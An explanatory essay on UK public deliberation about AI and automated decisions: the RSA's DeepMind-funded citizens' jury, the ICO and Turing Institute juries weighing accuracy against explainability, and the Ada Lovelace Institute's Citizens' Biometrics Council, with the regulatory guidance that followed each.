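# The RSA Forum for Ethical AI and public deliberation on AI in the UK

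## The RSA's case for asking citizens an open question about automated decisions

The Forum for Ethical AI was a British project in which members of the public discussed how organisations should use computers to make decisions about people. The Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce (RSA), a charity, ran it. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, paid for the project's main event, a citizens' jury that met in 2018. Other British bodies began consulting people about AI and data at around the same time, but chose different methods. They included the data protection regulator, a research body called the Ada Lovelace Institute and a government advisory centre.

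A citizens' jury is a small, diverse group of residents who hear witnesses over several days, discuss a set question and give a reasoned answer. Ned Crosby, an American political scientist who founded the Jefferson Center in Minnesota, devised the method in 1971. It borrows a good deal from the courtroom, but no one is obliged to act on the jury's answer.

The RSA's jury considered automated decision systems, which are computer systems that make, or help a person make, decisions about individuals or businesses. Not all of them use AI. Lenders had used them for years to score credit applications. By 2018, British public bodies were exploring or testing newer ones to reduce tax fraud, rate schools and hospitals, and decide where to send police patrols.

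### The argument for asking

The RSA set out its reasoning before the jury had finished. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Balaram, Greenham and Leonard defined ethical AI as "AI that is designed and implemented based on the public's values", meaning values that citizens and experts had worked out together through deliberation. Deliberation is discussion in which people learn about an issue, hear other views and weigh reasons before reaching a conclusion. The definition specifies a procedure, whereas a code of ethics would normally list principles such as fairness or privacy. Taken literally, the definition implies that a system nobody has deliberated about cannot count as ethical AI, however well it works.

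The case for such a demanding definition starts from the choices these systems involve, such as how much privacy to give up for security or which of several notions of fairness to satisfy. Technical knowledge doesn't settle these questions. Balaram and colleagues drew on the work of Iyad Rahwan of the MIT Media Lab. Engineers often keep a "human in the loop", a person who can correct a system and answer for its mistakes. Rahwan proposed putting society in the loop as well, so that the public settles the trade-offs that the system then applies to everyone. Laws and institutions already constrain officials, but the RSA saw no developed channel through which the public could do so, and it proposed deliberation as one.

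The RSA also warned that companies race to launch products and public bodies are short of money, so neither stops to ask the public. People who feel that technology is done to them may then resist it and lose benefits they would have wanted. *Democratising decisions about technology*, the RSA's final report of October 2019, gave the example of care.data, an NHS England scheme for sharing patient data. Most experts supported it, but NHS England shelved it after widespread anger that patients had neither known about it nor consented.

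These two arguments are harder to reconcile than the RSA suggested. A jury that rejects a technology has done its job if the aim is to let the public settle questions of value, but its verdict looks more like a failure if the aim is to avoid a backlash. In its press release, the RSA reported that few people knew about automated decisions and many opposed them, and concluded that public engagement could "improve these numbers significantly", which treats opposition as something to reduce. Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022), who ran their own jury on data systems, point out in *Researching Public Trust in Datafication* that distrust is often the appropriate response when an organisation hasn't earned trust.

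### The survey of April 2018

The numbers came from an attitude survey, which puts questions to a large sample of people without giving them time to learn about or discuss the subject. The polling company YouGov questioned 2,074 adults online on 16 and 17 April 2018 and weighted the answers to represent UK adults. From a list of uses of AI, 84% had heard of self-driving cars, but only 32% had heard of automated decision systems. YouGov then asked about seven kinds of decision.

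| Decision | Familiar with the use | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | 9% | 12% | 60% |
| Workplace | 14% | 11% | 60% |
| Immigration | 14% | 16% | 54% |
| Claims for social support | 19% | 17% | 52% |
| Health care | 19% | 20% | 48% |
| Financial services | 40% | 27% | 35% |
| Online content and advertisements | 49% | 26% | 28% |

Balaram and colleagues observed that the less familiar a use was, the less people tended to support it. The table shows this pattern, but the less familiar uses are also the more serious ones. A wrong decision about bail harms a person far more than a badly chosen advertisement, and seven data points can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of the stakes. Other answers suggest that the stakes mattered a good deal. Asked to pick their two main worries, 61% chose AI's lack of the empathy that important decisions require,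 while 31% chose the loss of human responsibility. More people said their support would grow with a right to have the decision process explained (36%) or with penalties for organisations that failed to monitor their systems (33%) than with more public engagement, the RSA's own remedy.

### The jury's four days

The jury was asked, "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" The RSA chose a single question to move discussion from AI ethics in general to conditions an organisation could apply. The wording let jurors name conditions nobody had put to them, which a questionnaire with fixed answers doesn't allow.

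The question was wide open about the conditions for using automated decision systems but much less open about refusing them. The words "if any" seem to allow a flat refusal, but in describing the plan, Balaram and colleagues wrote that jurors would not be "weighing in on whether these systems should be used" but would consider how regulators could make them transparent, fair and accountable. The RSA later acknowledged, among the method's drawbacks, that those who convene a jury often frame the issue from the top down and may miss what matters most to participants.

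A market research company recruited between 25 and 29 people from across England and Wales. Roughly equal numbers felt positive, negative and neutral about technology. They met on 12 and 13 May, 2 June and 13 October 2018. The RSA paid each juror £175 for the first weekend, then £80 and £100 for the two single days, and covered travel and accommodation. Jurors heard and questioned 24 expert witnesses.

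In the first exercise, jurors talked in small groups about how they made their own decisions, comparing, for instance, choosing a savings account with deciding whether an elderly parent should go into residential care. They agreed that no way of deciding is free of error. Jess Montgomery of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, then helped with the technical teaching, in which an algorithm was described as a recipe. Jurors tried the voice assistant Siri and a drawing program that guesses what the user is sketching, and read a *Harry Potter* chapter that a predictive keyboard had helped to write. The clumsiness of these tools calmed some fears about AI in general, and perhaps it also helped to hear that experts thought machines with the full range of human abilities were at least decades away, though neither would reassure a jury in the same way now.

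Jurors next said that machines might be faster, cheaper and more consistent, and that nobody can bribe them. But they also said that people might defer to the computer when it was wrong, and that consistency was not obviously the same as justice. One juror said, "To be fair we need to treat people differently."

Concrete examples helped focus the discussion. An employment lawyer described recruitment software that shortlists applicants, including a HireVue product that assessed candidates' voices and faces in video interviews. Jurors doubted the science behind it and asked whether a firm full of white men would get a system that preferred white men. They were more favourable towards software that helped decide pay rises and promotions. One woman preferred it because she believed her employer was discriminating against her because of her age. The lawyer then pointed out that a system for choosing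 whom to promote could also indicate whom to dismiss.

Jurors were most receptive to the use of AI in health care. Johan Ordish of the PHG Foundation, a health policy body at the University of Cambridge, presented InnerEye, which marks out the anatomy in a scan so that specialists can find and treat tumours faster. Jurors liked it, which the RSA attributed to their trust in the NHS and their awareness of how stretched it was. Their main worry was that data they shared with the NHS might later reach insurers.

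The jurors' response to software that outlines organs on a scan can't be compared directly with the 48% who opposed automated decisions in health care, because YouGov's example was deciding what treatment to prescribe. The difference between them is therefore not evidence that deliberation changed minds. In a later session, held with the data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, the RSA presented a case closer to YouGov's, a hypothetical system that predicted whether a patient would benefit from a treatment. Jurors became much more guarded. They wanted a person to deliver the decision face to face, an account of the policy behind it, and a way to challenge it. Balaram and colleagues had promised to survey the jurors to measure what an informed dialogue changed, but the final report contains no such results, so the size of any shift is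 unknown.

### The workshops on facial recognition

The jury was most pessimistic about police use of facial recognition. Several British forces were testing cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The RSA cited figures from the campaign group Big Brother Watch showing that the South Wales system had produced more than 2,400 false matches in 15 deployments. Some jurors thought the technology might reduce biased searches, but more of the discussion was negative, because jurors regarded the police as institutionally racist and expected the software to make that worse.

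The jury roughly mirrored the population, so it included only a few of the people with most to lose from such errors, such as young black men. The RSA reasoned that group discussion would drown out what was particular to their experience, so it held two separate workshops for young people from ethnic minorities, most of them men. The first was at Goldsmiths, a London university, in November 2018, and the second was at Hackney Community College in February 2019. Just over 20 people took part in total, and each workshop lasted two hours or a little more. Adam Elliott-Cooper, who had worked with groups that monitor abuses of police power, helped design the workshops. Participants also learned about their rights when the police stop and search them.

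Their contributions were of a different kind from the jury's. One participant, responding to the idea that 70% accuracy might be acceptable, said "It's easy to say 70 percent if you're never at risk" of a search. A couple of participants thought a perfectly accurate system might be fairer because it would screen everybody. Others replied that accuracy didn't matter if the police had filled the database with the wrong people.

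This is good evidence for the RSA's view that a jury alone would have missed something. But the timetable was flawed, because both workshops came after the jury's last day and the jurors never had to answer the person who objected to 70%. Balaram and colleagues had planned to use the workshops to test the jury's conclusions, which would have been more useful while the jurors could still revise them.

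### From the Durham risk tool to the conditions

The RSA's evidence supports its conclusion most clearly in the case of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, was using on people it had arrested. HART sorted them into three groups by their predicted risk of reoffending. It was a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, and used 34 variables, mostly about past offences but also including gender and postcode. People forecast to be at moderate risk became eligible for a programme called Checkpoint, in which they signed a four-month contract to work with a supervisor and avoided prosecution if they kept to it. A custody officer saw the forecast and made the final decision.

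The jury heard about HART from Sheena Urwin, who oversaw the tool at Durham, and Marion Oswald, an academic who had helped write a framework for police use of such algorithms. Oswald herself put some awkward questions to the jury, such as how anyone could argue with a forecast they couldn't understand. Still, both witnesses had inside knowledge of HART, and the RSA's account names no outside opponent of it.

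Jurors worried that using postcodes would bias HART against certain neighbourhoods, and debated whether 62% accuracy was enough. They asked whether an officer could overrule HART, and the witnesses repeatedly assured them that it only supported a human decision.

The jurors wanted regular audits because they doubted the systems' accuracy, and an appeal involving a person because they feared a machine that can't be reasoned with. Many rejected counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. An arrested man can't change his criminal record and can do little about his postcode, so such an explanation gives him little to act on. They wanted him to be told that a computer was involved, which criteria it used, what information it held about him and the main reasons for his risk category. But in recruitment, jurors wanted feedback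 that a rejected candidate could use next time.

The RSA sorted the jury's demands by the stage at which an organisation would have to meet them. Singh, who led the RSA's technology programme, wrote that nobody had set out to create a product, but the demands became a one-page toolkit of seven points. The fuller account of the jury's views contains several more.

| Stage | In the seven-point toolkit | Only in the fuller account |
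|---|---|---|
| Design | Unbiased training data; no more data than the purpose requires; anonymised data | The system predicts and a trained person decides; protection against hacking |
| Creation | Rules on responsibility for testing, monitoring and audit; independent outside audits | A back-up in case of malfunction; protection for people at risk of harm because of their race, religion or postcode |
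| Use | Accountability, for example through a legal right to an explanation and an appeal; safeguards in proportion to the possible harm | Staff training; clear notice that a system is in use; policies against unemployment |

Jurors were, in the RSA's word, "adamant" that a trained professional should work alongside the system, yet this point appears only in the text around the toolkit, not in the toolkit itself. Anxiety about jobs was also widespread, though facilitators kept steering the discussion back to the set question, which hung on the wall throughout. The concern still appeared in the long list of conditions, but not in the short one. An organisation that used only the toolkit would therefore miss two of the jurors' strongest concerns.

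### The design against the RSA's own standard

To its credit, the RSA published a table comparing its jury with good practice, in which it acknowledged that the panel broadly reflected England and Wales by gender, age and social background but was "not strictly representative". It was less frank in the report's summary and the press release, which both call the jurors a "diverse, representative group". The RSA had argued from the start that jurors represent the community by trying to judge on its behalf, as a criminal jury does, rather than statistically. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't justify treating the jury's views as the public's.

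Good practice also requires the commissioner, the body that orders the exercise, to take no part in delivering it. DeepMind commissioned the jury, and the RSA stated that the company had no part in devising or running it. The RSA itself designed the process, chose the witnesses with help from an advisory board it had also chosen, and lent staff to assist the independent lead facilitator. It was not neutral about the value of citizens' juries. Kennedy and colleagues argue that experts and facilitators always shape what a jury concludes, including in their own one-day jury of 12 people, where two of the researchers gave the expert evidence. If they are right, outside control would have changed the influences on the RSA's jurors but not removed them.

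The weakest point, to my reader's eye or anyone's, is the writing-up.

Jurors usually set out their own recommendations at the end, and Balaram and colleagues had promised a statement from this jury. Instead, RSA staff summarised each session, jurors corrected or approved the summary at the start of the next one, and staff wrote the final report from the summaries. No session followed the October day, so this procedure gave jurors no chance to check the last summary. The report gives no vote counts and attributes views to "some" or "several" citizens, so it is hard to tell a consensus from one person's remark. The RSA acknowledged that its team's role in condensing the discussion mattered, and suggested that future jurors might keep their own records.

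### What became of the result

The RSA's description of the method ends with institutions replying directly and publicly to the jury. An earlier RSA exercise, the Citizens' Economic Council, achieved something similar when the Bank of England decided afterwards to set up citizens' panels around the country. The 2019 report on the AI jury describes no comparable success and contains no formal reply from any company, police force or regulator. The experts who took part did say they better understood how people react to these systems and why.

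Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, doubted the impact of such exercises even before the final report came out. Its *How to stimulate effective public engagement on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2019), from a joint project with DeepMind, described the RSA's work and similar efforts as "one off moments" that could have only limited effect on policy, because they were hard to build on and few people in the wider AI debate noticed them.

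The most visible follow-up was in health, where the RSA worked with NHSX, the unit then responsible for digital technology in the NHS, on a second Forum project. *Patient AI* (Singh, 2019) presented the project as inspired by the jury. The RSA interviewed 12 professionals who developed, bought or used such technology, for about an hour each, rather than convening another jury. The interviewees recommended gradual adoption, solid evidence and a network of clinicians to champion good tools, and several wanted more public discussion.

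The RSA's *Artificial intelligence in the NHS* (2019), which launched that study, cited the jury as showing public support for experiment in health care under certain conditions, and added, "There is a mandate for innovation." Fewer than 30 people on a panel that was not strictly representative can't confer a mandate, and in the RSA's own survey, opponents of automated decisions in health care had outnumbered supporters by more than two to one. The jury could offer reasons and conditions, but the conditions are easily lost when its conclusions are described as a mandate.

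Durham police stopped using their risk tool, HART, in September 2020, according to Police Professional's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* gives the date as 2021. Both report Durham's explanation that constantly refreshing the model to satisfy ethical and legal oversight took too many resources. The jury was not the reason, though the jurors had asked for regular checks of this kind.

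In October 2019, the RSA said it would continue to convene the Forum and try other methods. An undated page in its project archive, *Forum for ethical AI*, describes the citizens' jury as the "first phase" of the work and lists no later one.

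## The regulator's case for making jurors choose between accuracy and explanation

The RSA's jurors could ask for explanations without saying what they would give up to get them. In early 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asked two other juries what they would give up. The ICO needed the answer for guidance it was writing with the Alan Turing Institute on how organisations should explain decisions made with AI. Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti had recommended that the two bodies work on this in a 2017 review of the British AI industry, and in April 2018 the government asked them to write the guidance. The two bodies named the work Project ExplAIn.

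### The reason for a forced choice

Explainability is how far an organisation can give the reasons for a system's decision in a form people understand. Some of the most accurate systems are hard to explain. A deep learning model adjusts a vast number of internal values as it trains, and even its makers often can't trace how those values produced a particular decision. If the rules required every organisation to give reasons, some might have to switch to simpler, less accurate systems, and more people would then receive wrong decisions.

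Researchers who ask people whether they want explanations rarely ask them to weigh any loss of accuracy. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 participants, who valued interpretable AI across many uses, and most of all for decisions with high stakes and scarce resources. But when interpretability reduced accuracy, participants put accuracy first in those same cases, a preference the researchers would have missed if they had asked only about interpretability.

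In their *Project explAIn Interim report*, published in June 2019, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute argued that jurors needed a clear choice between accuracy and explanation, because only that would show how much explanations mattered to them, and why. They had considered surveys and focus groups but thought the subject too complex for either. They also wanted opinions on very accurate but opaque systems, which were arguably rare at the time but which they thought might soon spread.

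### Two juries and three imaginary systems

The ICO co-commissioned the juries with the Greater Manchester Patient Safety Translational Research Centre, a publicly funded body at the University of Manchester that was studying public views of AI in health care. Citizens' Juries c.i.c., a social enterprise, organised them with Ned Crosby's Jefferson Center. According to the Jefferson Center, the Coventry jury met from 18 to 22 February 2019 and the Manchester jury from 25 February to 1 March. Each had 18 members, and the same two facilitators led both.

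The fullest account is *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021). The organisers advertised mainly on a job website, and 451 people applied for the 36 places, which paid £500 plus £25 for expenses. Recruiters matched the jurors to England's population by age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also matched jurors' prior views to answers to a question in the RSA's 2018 survey about how comfortable people were with fully automating more decisions as systems became more accurate and consistent. In the survey, 64% were not very or not at all comfortable, as were 23 of the 36 jurors (64%). This guarded against a panel of enthusiasts better than the RSA's equal thirds of positive, negative and neutral people. But the question was about removing humans from decisions, so the match doesn't show that the jurors began with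 typical views about explanation.

On the first two days, one witness introduced the trade-off and another introduced the law. Andre Freitas then argued for putting accuracy first, and Alan Winfield argued for explanations. An oversight panel of three outside experts had checked the materials for bias. The jurors spent the next two days on four scenarios: diagnosing strokes in the NHS, shortlisting job applicants for a private company, matching donated kidneys to patients, and choosing which offenders a police force should send to a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecuting them. In each scenario, the organisation could choose between the same three hypothetical systems.

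| System | Type of model | Accuracy | Wrong decisions in every 100 | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Expert system | 75% | 25 | Full: a person can trace the reasoning from start to end |
| B | Random forest | 85% | 15 | Partial: a person can tell which factors mattered, but not how |
| C | Deep learning | 95% | 5 | None |

Replacing System A with System C would prevent 20 wrong decisions in every 100, but nobody would be given reasons. Explanations can also help correct mistakes, since a person who knows the reasons for a decision may notice an error and get it put right. Suppose nobody can correct System C's five errors. System A would then do as well in the end if people caught and corrected 20 of its 25 errors, or 80%, and System B would do as well if they corrected 10 of its 15. That is conceivable for job applications, though 80% is a lot to hope for, but a stroke patient needs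 treatment immediately and has no time to appeal.

### How the jurors voted

Jurors rated the importance of an explanation in each scenario and then voted anonymously for a system.

| Scenario | Explanation very or fairly important | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 10 | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 13 | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 24 | 7 | 20 | 9 |
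| Criminal justice | 26 | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The kidney results are the best argument for the ICO's method. Thirteen jurors called an explanation important, but only three chose a system that would provide one, so at least ten wanted an explanation and gave it up for greater accuracy. If the ICO had asked an open question instead, those ten would probably have counted as supporters of explanation. In recruitment and criminal justice, by contrast, most jurors chose a system that gave at least some reasons, even though it would make more mistakes.

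For strokes, jurors wanted a fast, correct diagnosis and noted that patients don't usually ask how doctors reached one. On kidney transplants, one juror said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Jurors cared less about accuracy in recruitment because they doubted that any vacancy had a single best candidate, and they thought feedback would help applicants do better next time. They argued most passionately about criminal justice. Some wanted the offender to have a proper conversation with an officer about the decision, and one doubted that AI could detect a person's potential to reoffend. Of the eight who chose System C there, some thought it would protect the public better or remove the prejudices of individual officers.

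On the last day, most jurors agreed that how much an explanation matters depends on the setting, and none thought organisations should always provide one. Jurors mostly expected a machine to give reasons in settings where they would expect a person to.

The two juries voted much alike except on recruitment. Manchester's 18 jurors split equally between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose System B. Both groups saw the same materials and presentations, so the difference presumably came from who the jurors were and how their discussions went. The total of 20 votes for System B is therefore a weak guide to what a third jury would decide. The health results are much more reliable because they were one-sided in both cities. The RSA ran only one jury, so it could not compare results in this way.

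### Whether the choice was real

One objection to making jurors choose is that accuracy and explanation may not compete. Bell (2022) describes a dispute among researchers over whether the trade-off exists. One side holds that it seldom appears in practice and that organisations should always prefer simpler models. The ICO and the Turing Institute acknowledged the objection, and van der Veer and colleagues accept that a simple model is sometimes about as accurate as a complex one. The imaginary systems could also be very different from real ones. Durham's risk tool, which the criminal justice scenario closely resembles, was the same type of model as System B, but the accuracy figure that the RSA's jurors debated, 62%, was lower than even System A's.

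Evidence against the trade-off also came from industry. In March 2019 the ICO and the Turing Institute discussed the findings with data scientists, executives, lawyers and others at three roundtables. Participants were generally confident that they could explain their systems. Some executives said organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse when the real obstacle was cost. If they were right, many organisations were choosing between explanation and money, and a jury might be much less willing to give up explanations to save a company money. However, several jurors did count lower costs as a reason to do without explanations, especially where public money was at stake.

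The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute also conceded that they might have overemphasised accuracy. They left out robustness, meaning how well the systems would work when conditions changed, and their questions may have led jurors to think like the majority who receive a correct decision. Roundtable participants wondered whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being the patient with the wrong diagnosis. The lottery remark supports this concern because it reflects the winner's point of view. Patients who were passed over for a kidney would have more reason to ask why, and one Coventry juror worried that the data would favour people who were already healthier.

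Even if a machine scores highly for accuracy, the people who use it may make bad decisions. Some writers on medical AI have called it a "lethal prejudice" to put interpretability before accuracy. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley and co-authors reply that patients benefit only if doctors and patients interpret a system's output well, which is harder when nobody knows the reasons for it. A juror had made nearly the same point, predicting that doctors using a machine that was almost always right would sometimes follow it when it was wrong.

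The scenarios also differed in their witnesses. For the health scenarios, jurors watched interviews with a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association. For recruitment and criminal justice, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from a rejected applicant or an arrested person. Van der Veer and colleagues list this as a limitation because it makes the health and non-health votes harder to compare. It did not necessarily exaggerate the difference between them, since an arrested person might well have pushed the criminal justice vote further towards explanation.

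Kennedy and colleagues observed this kind of influence in their own jury. One of the researchers gave a talk on five benefits and five risks of data systems, ending with the danger that people defer to computers. Most of the questions that followed were about that danger. Jurors then added six criteria to their list, four of them directly related to deference. None of the six reached the top five that morning, although a demand for human fail-safes appeared in the jury's final list. The talk seems to have affected which issues the jurors considered more than which ones they prioritised. The RSA's two witnesses on the Durham tool could have influenced the RSA's jurors in the same way.

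Freitas and Winfield argued against each other over which priority should win, and the panel looked for bias towards either one. These safeguards gave the ICO's juries some protection, but they did not address bias in the question itself.

Later surveys favoured explanation over accuracy, unlike the jurors' votes on the health cases. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) found that people thought it important to understand AI decisions even if that meant some loss of accuracy. *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)?*, a survey by the British social research organisation NatCen, also found that the public put explainability ahead of accuracy. These respondents hadn't heard five days of evidence, as the jurors had, and their answers concerned AI in general, whereas the jurors judged particular cases. But 31% of NatCen's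 respondents preferred humans to make and explain decisions, which the ICO's jurors couldn't choose when they voted because all three of their options were automated systems.

### What each kind of question can find out

The ICO learned how much people would give up, while the RSA learned what they wanted, including the details an arrested person should receive. The ICO never asked its jurors what an explanation should contain, what form it should take or when people should get it. It admitted that its findings therefore didn't translate directly into advice for organisations, which was awkward because the research was for a guidance document.

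On health care, the RSA's jurors wanted reasons for a treatment decision, while the ICO's jurors voted to do without them. These results are compatible if people want reasons but want a correct decision more. The ICO's jurors still expected a doctor to tell patients about a kidney match and answer their questions.

The forced choice is easier to check because it produces a vote count, which the RSA's report lacks. Both of the ICO's juries also produced reports in their own words. But whoever writes the options has already decided what the problem is. Pop Stefanija and Heyman, in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, found that a strict format also limited which problems jurors could raise in a Brussels jury on an imaginary AI system for rationing electricity. An organiser could reduce this difficulty by running an open session first and basing the choices on what people said there. The ICO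 borrowed a recruitment question from the RSA's survey but took its trade-off between accuracy and explanation from a debate among experts.

### From the votes to the guidance

Unlike the RSA, the ICO knew how it would use the jurors' answers before it questioned them. Hubbard (2019), in *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*, promised on the regulator's behalf that the findings would feed directly into the guidance. A draft followed in December 2019 and the final version in May 2020.

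The final guidance reflects the jurors' influence. Its chapter *What are the contextual factors?* lists five factors that affect which explanation people need: the sector, the impact on the person, the type of data, the urgency and the audience. The ICO credits this list to its own research, "particularly with members of the public". Jurors had said that a kidney patient can't change the facts behind a match, whereas a job applicant can act on feedback. The guidance draws the same distinction between biological data and data about behaviour.

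The ICO did not adopt the jurors' most popular answer. Van der Veer and colleagues concluded that a blanket right to explanations might go against people's preferences and interests, and suggested different rules for different fields. In their 2019 draft of *Explaining decisions made with AI*, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute told organisations that they were still expected under data protection law to explain every AI-assisted decision that used personal data, with no exception for health care. They broadened the definition of an explanation to include who is responsible for a system, how fair it is and how its makers tested its safety, as well as the reasoning behind a decision. A hospital can tell a stroke patient how reliable the system is and what happens next, and leave the reasoning to the doctor. This broader definition is a sensible reading of the votes, but the jurors never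 voted on it, because the ICO had offered them only full, partial or no explanation of a system's reasoning.

The guidance has never been a statutory code. After the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, the ICO added a notice to the web page for *Explaining decisions made with AI* saying that the guidance was under review. By July 2026, the notice on *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* stated only that the Act's data protection provisions were in force, and the text below it was unchanged. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes how the law generally banned fully automated decisions with serious effects, allowing only narrow exceptions, and now permits them with safeguards. That change took effect on 5 February 2026. It makes such decisions easier to introduce, so more people have reason to want an explanation.

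The ICO opened a consultation on separate draft guidance about automated decisions on 31 March 2026. The draft warned organisations against overly technical explanations, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026). The ICO aimed the consultation at data protection officers, compliance staff and technical leads, though members of the public could also respond (ICO, 2026). Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 also require the ICO to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026) expected later that year. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, so organisations are still working from the 2020 text.

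## The case for panels that can be recalled, and for surveys that track opinion

A jury that meets for a single week can't judge what an organisation later does with its answer, but some members of the Citizens' Biometrics Council had that chance. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute that studies data and AI, convened the Council in 2020, and two years later the ICO asked 30 of the members what they thought of the ICO's plans. The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) tracked opinion by asking a new sample of several thousand people many of the same questions in each round.

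### A council of 50

Biometric technologies identify people by physical characteristics such as their faces, voices and fingerprints. In 2019 the institute called for a moratorium on facial recognition and surveyed about 4,000 adults. According to Peppin's *Who cares what the public think?* (2022), 70% supported the use of facial recognition in police investigations but only 4% supported it in hiring, and 55% wanted the government to restrict police use to specific circumstances. The answers couldn't show which circumstances people had in mind. Paul Wiles, the Biometrics Commissioner until 2020, argued that simple opinion surveys were a poor guide to public sentiment on such questions because people needed a public debate before they could reach an informed view.

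In *How to make a Citizens’ Biometrics Council* (2021), the institute said it chose a council because a jury of 20 to 30 people might not cover so broad a subject, and an assembly of 100 or more might go deeper but lose focus. A council was also the most ambitious exercise it could afford. Cost may have mattered most, since it isn't obvious why 100 people would lose focus on a question that 50 could handle.

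Hopkins Van Mil, a company that runs public discussions, worked with a market research agency to recruit 30 people from around Bristol and 30 from around Manchester. Peppin's *The Citizens’ Biometrics Council* (2021) says the recruiters looked for a mix of backgrounds and attitudes to data, not a statistical sample. The institute also set up three smaller groups, for people from ethnic minorities, disabled people and LGBTQI+ people. Each had seven to twelve members and met for about two hours before the Council began, to say what it should discuss, and again afterwards to review its findings. At least one person from each group also sat on the Council. This was a better arrangement than the RSA's, whose workshops for young people from ethnic minorities came too late to influence its jury. Even so, LGBTQI+ participants observed that the Council talked more about racial injustice than about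 prejudice against gay and transgender people.

The two groups were about halfway through their weekend workshops when the country locked down in March 2020. They finished on Zoom that autumn with 50 members, after some had dropped out and the institute had recruited a few replacements. The institute counts 60 hours of workshops, but this seems to combine both groups' hours, so each member probably attended about 30.

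Members questioned speakers from the Metropolitan Police, the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the ICO and companies that sell biometric products, among others. The institute doubted that anyone could write neutral teaching material, so it presented conflicting views and let members challenge all of them.

Three people on the oversight panel, from the ICO, the Metropolitan Police and the identity company Yoti, also gave evidence, which is awkward because the panel was meant to check the evidence for balance. The institute, which had already called for a moratorium, chose the materials and speakers and wrote the report. The Council recommended that nobody introduce biometric technologies on a large scale until new laws were in place. This is close to the institute's own position, and it is hard to know whether members would have reached it under another organiser. But they didn't favour sweeping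 bans, and the institute published their recommendations in their own words with only minor edits, whereas RSA staff wrote up the conclusions of the RSA's jury.

### What the members asked for

The Council's question was "What is or isn't OK when it comes to the use of biometric technologies?" Members produced 30 recommendations, nine of them about law and oversight. They wanted a Biometrics Act with penalties that could include prison, and a single independent body that could license uses and punish abuses. Businesses would have to ask people to opt in, and a gym or bank would have to destroy a customer's biometric data when the customer left.

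Members wrote these recommendations in small groups, and the institute didn't ask the whole Council to agree on them. Some of them conflict. One called for 99% accuracy in police uses and at least 95% elsewhere, and another for 100%. Without a vote, a police force could cite whichever figure suited it. The call for stronger law is better supported because several groups made it separately. When speakers asked what would happen if the technology became completely accurate, most members thought it would still need safeguards.

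Alongside the Council, the institute commissioned Matthew Ryder, a barrister, to lead an independent review of the law. The Council would say what the public considered acceptable, and Ryder's team would work out what the law allowed and what Parliament might need to change. This division made sense because 50 residents can't be expected to draft legislation, and a barrister has no special authority over what the public should accept. In 2022 Ryder's team concluded that the legal framework was not fit for purpose. The two exercises reached similar conclusions, but they weren't entirely separate. The Ada Lovelace Institute's project page *The Citizens’ Biometrics Council* states that the Council's recommendations would feed into the legal review.

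The institute had no power to carry out the recommendations and told members so. By August 2021 it had discussed the Council with more than 20 charities, journalists and research organisations. It had no plans to run the Council again, because it thought those who develop, use and regulate biometrics should consult the public themselves.

### The recall

The ICO took up that responsibility in summer 2022, while it was preparing guidance on biometric data. Hopkins Van Mil wrote to the original members, and within 48 hours 32 had agreed to return, two more than the budget allowed for. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023) describes three online workshops held in November 2022, which lasted a little over five hours in total. ICO staff explained the regulator's powers and draft proposals, and answered questions.

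Members were largely reassured to see fairness, consent and transparency in the proposals, but they were much less sure that the ICO could enforce them. Some suspected that a company worth billions would treat a fine of a few million pounds as a cost of doing business, and one asked how the ICO would even find out which firms were using biometrics. Members suggested a public register of biometric uses, and a requirement for organisations to get approval before starting. A disabled member whose fingers weren't straight asked whether fingerprint systems would leave people like them behind. The ICO was offering guidance, but when asked to choose, 25 of 29 members said that binding rules were more important.

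The ICO published its draft guidance on biometric recognition in August 2023 and the final version in February 2024. It credited the members with helping it in "framing what the law expects organisations to do", but it didn't name anything in the draft that they had changed, so the credit is hard to check. The case for the recall looks stronger when compared with the public consultation on the draft, which drew 49 responses, most of them from employers, suppliers of biometric products and trade bodies. The ICO had also considered research from the British Youth Council, but the recalled members gave it the views of people whose faces and fingerprints organisations would be collecting, which the consultation mostly didn't.

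It is unclear whether being recalled gave members more influence than a single event would have. The ICO's 2019 jurors met only once, yet their views are recognisable in its guidance on explaining AI decisions, while the recalled members' influence is harder to trace. In both cases a regulator was about to write guidance and wanted an answer, which the Council had lacked in 2020. This seems to have mattered more than whether people met once or twice. The second meeting did let members compare the ICO's plans with their own recommendations and tell its staff where the plans fell short. It was also quick, because members did not need the time the organisers had set aside for getting reacquainted with the subject.

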